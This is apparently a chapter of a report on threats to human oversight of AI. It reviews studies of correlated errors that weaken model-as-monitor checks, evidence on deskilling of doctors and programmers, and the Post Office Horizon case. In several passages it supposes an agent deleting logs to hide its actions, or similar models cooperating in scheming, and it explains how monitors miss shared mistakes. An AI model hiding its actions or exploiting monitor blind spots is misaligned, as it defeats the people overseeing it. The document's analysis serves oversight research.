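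Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the arrangements that keep scientists' approaches varied can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. Delay does more harm when somebody is trying to prevent agreement. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models policy makers who hear from both scientists and a propagandist. A slower scientific debate can help the scientists find the truth while giving the propagandist more time to mislead everyone else. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many methods that help teams solve problems do so by keeping several solutions under consideration while the group moves towards agreement. With a dangerous AI system, society may need to stop exploring before the evidence is clear.

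Scientists had time to test rival explanations for the ozone hole. In late 1985 they still took three seriously: chlorine from CFCs, an upward flow of ozone-poor air, and the solar cycle. An airborne expedition in 1987 settled the question in favour of chlorine. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, the same year. Bhartia and McPeters note that plans to phase out CFCs predated the discovery of the hole, but think the discovery did much to make the public and policy makers accept those plans.

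Institutions can shorten the wait by agreeing in advance on what one person's doubts can stop. Under the FDA's rules, for example, Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide's approval without first convincing most of the agency that the drug was dangerous.

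## Do people and AI models now share the same blind spots?

AI models could share mistakes with each other, and their users could also adopt those mistakes. The first can happen without the second, and each would weaken a different defence. If models make the same mistakes, a company that uses one model to check another gets less protection than it expects. If users come to make the same mistakes as their models, the people who might have noticed what the models missed will miss it too. Since 2025, researchers have measured the similarity between models in several ways, but they have much less evidence about users.

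### How alike models' mistakes are

Two good models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how far two models' agreement exceeds what unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82% by chance. A pair that matched on 91% would score 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

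Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from a public leaderboard, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across more than 350 models. In one of its datasets, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Chance would produce a match a third of the time, because each question had three wrong options. Models from the same company tended to be more alike, but accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies.

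Some of this overlap may have ordinary causes. Question writers often include a tempting wrong answer, which people also choose. And if the answer key is mistaken, every good model will give the same "wrong" answer, which makes accurate models look more alike than they are. These explanations hardly account for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, yet using one to check the other would have provided almost no check.

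The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its AI model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the models may have been right to reject them. Still, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected had less chance of a different verdict elsewhere than if the firms had judged independently.

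Kohli found that nine AI models from seven families, used as judges, provided only as much information as 2.18 independent judges, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that this rate would have been about 0.02% if the judges' errors were independent.

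Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from rival developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy. On items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent judges, so ambiguous items don't explain most of the result.

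Kohli also estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. That comparison favours people, because Kohli draws answers at random from the 100 annotators, which ignores any habits that particular annotators share. The scoring also favours people, because a mistake counts as the correct answer if most people make it, so the test can't reveal a blind spot that most people have.

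Many of the models in these tests are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That is more than twice the 2.3% that Chen's statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so all the models seem to fail on some problems for a common reason. With only 17 failures, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

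### When one model monitors another

Companies already use AI models to screen the output of other models, since people can't read all of it. A monitor can correct a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied the simplest version of this arrangement, in which two models separately judge whether a written claim is true. It tested 15 models that anyone can download, from five families. Among the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted, less than 3% were false on simple facts, compared with between 8% and 37% on three harder datasets, which covered inference, yes/no questions and film reviews.

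The 37% comes from the worst of these datasets. The models also had to answer yes or no with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a monitor that reasons before answering might do better.

Using a monitor from another developer helped very little. Gorbett and colleagues measured this with probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. The correlation between two probes' errors was 0.36 when the models came from the same family and 0.26 when they didn't. But both probes accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs, and with another type of probe the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The gain is small because about half of the shared errors would have occurred even if the two models' errors had been independent.

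Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn much more by testing the pair it means to use than by checking that the two models have different makers. But testing requires correct answers, and oversight is hardest where nobody has them. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking models about both a claim and its opposite. A model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two models both do this, a tester can tell that they share an error without knowing the correct answer.

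On the three harder datasets, this check proved that at least 2% to 11% of the claims a typical pair accepted were false. It can't catch models that are consistently wrong, because a pair that accepts only the false claim looks the same as a pair that accepts only the true one. The check therefore reveals least about models that answer consistently, which are attractive as monitors.

Differences in ability also distort how models grade each other. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given itself. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't recognise correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models similar to themselves. The largest of their three Qwen judges marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67%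 of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. If a company's newest model is its most capable, any older model that monitors it could let shared mistakes through and object to good work.

All these tests concern honest mistakes, but an alignment failure may be deliberate. If an agent deletes a log to hide what it has done, a monitor with the same gaps in its knowledge of chemistry might still easily see that this is wrong. Shared errors matter more when the failure rests on a misjudgement, for instance if the agent and the monitor both read "clean up the workspace" as permission to delete the log. Goel and colleagues also raise the possibility that similar agents could cooperate more easily, including in scheming.

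There is strong evidence that a second model adds less protection than its users might assume, at least on questions with definite answers. No one yet knows how often monitors miss misbehaviour by real agents because both models have the same blind spots. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, and they note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text written by another.

### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

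*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) investigated whether models' errors had spread to people. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events that people had already forecast on the website Metaculus. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical of human forecasters. Excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

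A correlation of that size is less striking than it looks, because when something happens that everyone thought unlikely, every forecaster has a large error in the same direction, however they reached their forecasts. If half the events happened, two people who picked their probabilities at random would have an error correlation of 0.75. To show that the models share more than this effect, Spiro would have to compare their forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The human figure is also a fair comparison only if it was calculated from the same kind of error. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common bias.

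To test whether AI models had influenced people, Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the answers the models would later give, but they also moved towards the correct answers, as forecasts should when new evidence arrives. After accounting for this, Spiro detected no influence from the models. However, a study of this size would detect a true effect as large as Spiro's estimate only 23% of the time.

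The "after" forecasts date from February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. None of the three models existed then, so they stand in for whatever chatbot a forecaster might have used, and all three are now several generations old. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to AI, since their average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model. So Spiro's result doesn't rule out that AI strongly influenced less skilled people, or that it strongly influences the same forecasters today.

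People who have never used a chatbot could also share its blind spots, if the chatbot learned them from what people had written. Spiro suggests that models learned their forecasting biases this way. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus community tended to overestimate the likelihood of the same kinds of events that the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both were about 25 percentage points too high. But with so few topics the correlation could be chance, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

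### Arguments and metaphors

Questions in public debate usually have no agreed correct answer, so researchers have to compare the range of arguments people and models make. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates, each of which included short essays by several invited writers. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When the question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility, as did two of the nine human writers. Others wrote about hand-washing, advertising and religious ritual.

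The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The newspaper's editors presumably chose writers who would disagree, and the researchers reduced each model's several answers to one representative argument, which removed its rarer ideas. When they asked for varied essays instead, each model produced many more distinct arguments, and a typical model covered about half of the humans' arguments. Together, the five models covered 98% of the arguments made by several writers but only 68% of those made by only one. Prompting for variety therefore recovers common views more easily than unusual ones, and an early warning about an AI system may well be unusual.

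Automatic evaluators may add to the problem. The researchers tested six, including reward models of the kind developers use in training, and all six tended to prefer essays with common arguments. If an institution used such an evaluator to rank incoming warnings, it might place a correct but unfamiliar one near the bottom.

The better-known claim that models lack variety comes from Jiang and colleagues, who named the problem the "Artificial Hivemind" in 2025. In their main example, they asked each of 25 models fifty times for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers fell into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The highest possible score is 1. Across a range of prompts, more than 60% of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored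 above 0.8, while pairs of answers to different prompts typically scored about 0.11.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., September 2026) objected that this comparison was too easy to pass. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will score higher than answers to different prompts even if their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief. The paper found that pairs of answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 when they shared a prompt, and 20% to 32% of these pairs passed 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains after this correction.

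Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted the metaphors by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers they collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of the answers from the original study that they could examine. Weaving, supposedly the other main cluster, appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers. So the description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers were still heavily concentrated on one idea.

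People might be just as repetitive, since the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some in a small trial but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Similar wording is therefore weak evidence of similar thinking, and varied wording can hide a narrow range of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, one measure of variety in the embeddings more than tripled, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance. *Argument Collapse* examines thinking more directly because it compares what the essays argue. An AI model made the comparisons, but it agreed with human annotators 93% of the time about whether two main arguments substantially overlapped.

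Both studies examined what models write by themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite Padmakumar and He (2024), who found that when people wrote with a model trained to follow instructions, the content of their texts became less diverse. Public debate will therefore probably contain a narrower range of arguments where AI does much of the drafting. That wouldn't show that the public is also coming to hold the same mistaken beliefs, because someone can submit a conventional essay and still hold an unconventional opinion.

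### The people who check AI systems

The people who oversee AI systems could be unusually resistant to shared errors or unusually exposed to them. The Metaculus forecasters are the nearest comparison in this research because they are skilled and care about being right. They showed no detectable influence in early 2023, but a safety researcher in late 2026 may use AI to read logs, write tests and suggest explanations, which gives a model's mistakes many more ways to enter the work.

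Overseers may also misread a group of models' answers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show mathematically that disagreement is normal even in an excellent panel. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two of them will dissent 61% of the time. A user who sees this dissent might trust the panel too little. When all the advisers agree, the user can't tell whether they are all right or all wrong. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often treated related sources as independent, which would make a unanimous answer seem more reliable than it is.

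When judges disagree too rarely, they may be making the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges were each right about 68% of the time, so if they had been independent and every item equally hard, all nine would have been right on about 3% of items. They agreed unanimously on 32%. Easy items could explain some of the excess, and Sasahara and colleagues recommend allowing for difficulty before attributing it to shared errors. An overseer who recorded how often judges were right and how often they agreed would at least know when a panel's agreement was weak evidence.

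Adding people to the panel should help if they still make different mistakes from the models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes research by Abels and Lenaerts (2025) on groups of 2 to 16 members. Individual models were more accurate than individual people, but the people were more varied. Mixed groups did better than all-human or all-model groups. This benefit would shrink if each person consulted a model before answering.

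A provider could test its own staff for shared blind spots by planting faults in a set of transcripts, having some reviewers examine them with an AI assistant and others without, and comparing which faults each group missed. If the assisted reviewers found more faults overall but all missed the same few, the assistant would have helped each reviewer find more faults while giving the team a blind spot.

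## Is AI use wearing away the expertise that oversight needs?

A person who checks an AI system adds little unless they can still find faults that the system misses. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation makes this hard, using the case of industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator watched it. If the computer failed, the operator needed skill at the controls to take over and an understanding of the process to work out what had gone wrong. Experienced operators could bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with very few adjustments, while novices overshot the target in both directions. But an operator who only watches doesn't use these skills, so they fade. After a few years, a former expert may be a novice again and still have to deal with the unusual failures that the computer could not handle.

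AI could have this effect on the people who oversee it, but losing a skill is different from never acquiring it. A programmer who hasn't traced a fault by hand for two years may have lost the skill, but might recover it with a few weeks of practice. A new graduate who has always let an AI system trace faults would have to learn it from scratch. In both cases, the missing skill matters only if people still need it.

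### Doctors who work with and without AI

The most direct evidence about losing a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which the software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Since many doctors use the software for only some of their patients, researchers can see how well those doctors do without it.

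Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how often doctors at several Polish centres found adenomas without AI, before and after AI was introduced. The rate fell from 28.4% of examinations before to 22.4% in the three months after. Bengio and colleagues cite this study for a decline of about 6%, but the fall was six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. If the patients were similar, the doctors were missing roughly one in five of the patients with adenomas they would once have found.

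Other things had changed at the centres too. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Another commentator, Allan Tucker, mentions major changes to the endoscopy department midway through the study. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. For example, someone used to software that highlights growths might search the screen less actively. Such a habit might be easy to reverse, but growths could still be missed in patients examined before then.

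*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six of the doctors had already performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Among the experienced doctors, the share changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%.

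The 36.3% mostly reflects who was doing the examinations rather than a lasting improvement. The three less experienced doctors with the lowest rates at the start performed only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI. These doctors had also gained well over a year of practice by then, which might have been expected to improve their results, so the lack of change could hide a small loss of skill.

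The experienced doctors are the better comparison with Poland. Their results are compatible with anything from a modest improvement to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial therefore makes a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but it can't rule out a fall of four or five percentage points.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish study counted adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm. In the Norwegian study, doctors estimated the size of each polyp by eye, and only those of at least 5 mm counted. A doctor who had begun to miss smaller growths would score worse on the Polish measure but the same on the Norwegian one. These growths are the least likely to become dangerous, but they make up much of what the software helps doctors find.

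Timing may explain more of the disagreement. The Polish study tested doctors on unassisted examinations while they were still using AI for other patients. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and for the experienced ones the last phase came, on average, about four months after the phase with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, both studies could be right, and the Polish one would be the better guide to AI oversight, because someone who uses AI every day to check AI systems never stops using it as the Norwegian doctors did.

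A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues complicates this explanation. Its doctors worked both with and without AI for three years, and their unassisted detection held up. Those with high detection rates even seemed to improve, though three years of practice might explain that. The patients in the two groups also differed. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of unassisted examinations but only 0.7% of assisted ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team argues that these cancers were too large for AI to have made much difference, and that unmeasured differences between the groups more likely explain the gap. But such differences could also have hidden a loss of skill.

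Sánchez classes the Polish result as a signal, meaning it suggests a hypothesis but doesn't establish it. That seems right, and the same caution applies to the reassuring studies. The review also covers experiments in which the AI was wrong, which is the situation an overseer has to handle. People reading medical scans became much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and wrong advice from a model misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. These are cases of misplaced trust, which can affect people whose own skill is intact.

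### What a short session can show

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of cause than hospital studies, because hospitals rarely change one thing at a time. Liu and colleagues ran three in 2026, with 1,222 online participants in total, and reported them in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the chatbot the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

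Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose whom to count. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying from the chatbot. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers instead decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took at the start without AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap of 76% against 89%.

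How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. When they later worked without AI, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had scored about equally on the opening test. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who mainly asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

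These experiments show that people who have AI do their practice problems get less benefit from the practice, but they don't show a lasting decline. The sessions took about 15 minutes, which is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, and the test came immediately afterwards. Some participants may have done worse because they were annoyed at losing the chatbot, or were out of practice compared with people who had just done 11 or 12 problems by hand. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to persist. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether it would grow or shrink with daily use.

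### Learning to find the fault

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a skill much closer to AI oversight. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15 percentage points) and had not completed the tasks significantly faster.

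The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which asked people to identify and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. People learned how Trio works by resolving some of those errors. For example, one warning appears when a program starts an operation but never waits for its result, and fixing it requires understanding how Trio handles such operations. The researchers had not originally planned to compare types of question, so the debugging result is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

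They also watched recordings of the AI group at work. Four programmers who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code averaged 24% on the quiz and were the slowest to finish. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that these groups are very small and that the experiment did not formally test the difference between them. Still, the pattern resembles that of the fractions experiment, where people who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI.

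The programmers who used AI learned less about Trio during one short session, which is different from losing skills they already had. They had no reason to care about Trio afterward, and another hour of study might have closed the gap. But most of the programmers had at least four years of experience, and those without AI did better at every level of experience. Experts are still beginners with unfamiliar systems, and people who investigate AI models meet such systems all the time. They could keep every skill they had in 2024 and still understand the newest models badly.

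Working programmers describe similar changes. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they reported that with AI they less often break large problems into parts or use a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program line by line. Most of the junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. Some had made rules to guard against this, such as never using a function unless they understood the reason for it.

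### Skills that engineers say they no longer need

Anthropic has studied its own staff, some of whom build and test the models that society may need to oversee. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Anthropic's model Claude. They had to supervise the rest, and supervising Claude takes the same coding skills that heavy use of Claude may weaken. The company calls this the "paradox of supervision". One employee worried "much more about the oversight and supervision problem" than about their own skill set. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

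Employees also said they used to pick up such experience by debugging hard problems by hand. They read a lot of code that turned out to be irrelevant, and in the process learned how the whole system worked. Claude finds the fault directly, so engineers fix it sooner but learn less about the rest of the system. Some staff now do certain tasks without Claude to stay in practice.

Others weren't worried. One admitted to losing software engineering skills but said "I just don't need them anymore!" and thought they would come back if necessary. Some compared AI to earlier programming languages that took over low-level work such as managing memory. Most programmers stopped learning to do that work, and software development carried on. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues ask fewer questions but thought they learn faster from Claude.

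The comparison with programming languages works for ordinary software. A compiler translates code into machine instructions by fixed rules, and engineers have had decades to find its faults. An AI agent is much less predictable, and people oversee it partly because it might act on aims that nobody intended. So a skill could be obsolete for writing software but still necessary for catching an agent that has hidden something in the software it wrote. Machine-checked proofs can take over only part of this work.

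Whether people could regain a lost skill in time depends on how much warning they have. An evaluator with a month's notice of an audit could practise beforehand, but if an agent is deleting its logs, the investigation depends on people who can already read them.

Anthropic asked employees about their skills but didn't test them, so the study doesn't show which employees are right. The answers weren't anonymous, and the interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, who may have had stronger views than their colleagues. The survey dates from August 2025, when the most capable models available to staff were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Over the previous six months, the longest run of actions that Claude Code (the company's programming agent) took without human input had risen from about 10 to 21 in the average session. Engineers who supervise newer models probably get even less practice.

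Longer studies of professionals are scarce. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, cites one that followed cancer specialists for a year and found that their expertise gradually eroded after early gains in productivity. The Google paper argues, like Anthropic's, that the expertise at risk is what people need to supervise AI. It attributes the problem to training methods that reward a model for satisfying users immediately. These methods do little to encourage a model to offer a hint when the user would prefer the answer.

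### Fewer students of computing

Oversight also depends on training new experts. In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total enrolment barely changed, and enrolment in health subjects grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges. These figures are preliminary.

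A fall of 12.4% in one year is steeper than it sounds, because most students were already enrolled the year before. In a four-year course with equal year groups and no students changing subject, the new intake would have to halve to cause a fall that large. In practice, some of the decline must come from students changing subject.

The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links the year's enrolment trends to AI-driven uncertainty about technology careers, but also to the cost of college and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. Insofar as AI is the cause, this is the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues expected, in which people stop training for work they think AI will soon do. That choice may be sensible for a student even if it later leaves society short of expertise, as in Acemoglu and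 colleagues' model of knowledge collapse.

The number of computing students is only a rough guide to how many people will be able to oversee AI. Oversight needs far fewer people than the software industry does, and it might recruit more easily if ordinary programming jobs became scarce. The students who still choose computing may also be the most interested in it. Someone who started a four-year degree in 2026 won't graduate until 2030, so we can't infer much from the decline about who will be able to investigate a failure before then. A shortage of entry-level work could do more harm, since people learn to diagnose faults mainly by working for years on real systems that fail.

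### What nobody has measured in evaluators and regulators

None of these studies tested professional AI evaluators or the officials who regulate AI models. They don't show how well evaluators can find faults without AI, whether evaluators have got worse at it since they began using AI, or whether new recruits learn as much as their predecessors did. It is also unclear how much expertise regulators had before they began using AI. An agency can lack expertise for reasons unrelated to its staff's use of AI, such as never hiring enough engineers or leaving the technical work to the company it regulates, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing.

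An evaluation institute could copy the Norwegian trial's design. Its staff would look for planted faults in transcripts of an AI agent's work, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. But most evaluators presumably use AI already, so it is too late to measure how good they were before they started. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, the institute would also need results from about 800 transcripts in the first phase and 800 in the last. Twenty people could manage that if each examined 40 transcripts per phase, though the faults would have to vary enough that nobody learned to expect them.

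Keeping AI out of the unassisted phases could be hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about 25% did, despite more explicit instructions. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens. Every phase would also need the same kind of task. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments, where AI was available, than in supervised exams without it. Because the exams also differed in format, timing and how much they counted, the researchers couldn't attribute the gap to AI.

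Evaluators' performance with AI is also worth testing, because an evaluator could become worse at working alone while finding more faults with the AI than before. The phase with AI should include faults that the assistant is known to miss, to show whether the evaluator still catches them. An institute could begin by testing new recruits before it gives them any AI tools and again every six months.

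## What happens when only the supplier understands the system

Skilled investigators still need access to the system they investigate. If the supplier controls that access, people can notice a fault for years without being able to show what caused it. This happened to British post office managers from about 2000, and something similar happened to the American aviation regulator before two airliners crashed.

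### Shortfalls at the Post Office

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices under contract, and the Post Office held them responsible for money missing from their branches. From about 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied and ran. Every four or five weeks they counted their cash and stock and entered the totals, which Horizon compared with its own record of the branch's transactions. If Horizon had lost or duplicated a transaction, the branch could appear to be short of money when none was missing.

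Sub-postmasters began to complain about Horizon almost as soon as they had it. Some Fujitsu employees had discovered even earlier that it could show false gains and losses, according to the *Introduction* to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025). In February 2006 a Fujitsu engineer wrote that one problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". The inquiry also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make such errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

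Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, the High Court's ruling on the system, explains why the complaints failed. A sub-postmaster could see only one branch, and could print its transaction logs for only 42 days (later 60). Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and its chief architect testified that this was deliberate. Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and these could look like the sub-postmaster's own. Many sub-postmasters have since said that helpline staff told them nobody else was having trouble.

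The Post Office couldn't diagnose the faults either. Only Fujitsu's audit store recorded which keys someone in a branch had pressed. The Post Office had to request these records from Fujitsu and pay hundreds of pounds for each request beyond an annual allowance. It often relied on its own management data instead. In October 2012 those data indicated that the sub-postmaster at Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 bill payment. He paid the money but denied reversing the payment, and hired a forensic accountant to protect his reputation. Fujitsu then checked the audit data, which showed that he was right. As Fraser points out, the error would never have been discovered if he had paid without disputing it.

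When sub-postmasters described what had happened, the Post Office tended to reply that it was impossible. Latif, a sub-postmaster whom the Post Office had trusted to train others, testified that £2,000 had disappeared from Horizon when he transferred it between two terminals. The Post Office answered that this could not have happened if he had followed the right steps. Its barrister suggested that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money to a Horizon fault. Fraser disagreed, because Fujitsu's own records contained a great many incidents that might have affected branch accounts.

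Even if faults had been rare, the comparison with lightning would have been misleading. Suppose 12,000 branches each balance their accounts 12 times a year, and a fault creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 times they do so. That would produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. Investigators look only at branches where money seems to be missing, so they need to know how often a shortfall comes from a fault rather than from theft or carelessness. Someone who assumes the system is reliable will blame every shortfall on the people using it, and so will treat each new case as more evidence of dishonesty and never as evidence against the system.

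### Who had to prove what

English law made the sub-postmasters' position worse. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record in court had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing this rule, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless shown otherwise. If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, whoever is relying on the record must then prove that it was working.

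That arrangement is reasonable when the user can see the fault, as when a till prints gibberish. But according to Computer Weekly, the barrister Paul Marshall explained that the accused sub-postmasters could only point to the shortfall. Theft would have produced the same shortfall. The records that might have raised a doubt belonged to Fujitsu, so a defendant needed those records to raise the doubt that would have justified demanding them.

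DIGIT reports that the government blames the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, not on the presumption, and argues that changing the presumption would not stop people misleading a court. Fraser's findings partly support this. In remarks preserved by News Sniffer, he said he had "very grave concerns" about the truth of what Fujitsu employees had told other courts about known bugs. The old rule was also fairly weak, since a short statement from a witness who knew the computer could often satisfy it. But a prosecutor who has to prove that a system is reliable at least has to ask its supplier about faults, and the defence can then question the answer.

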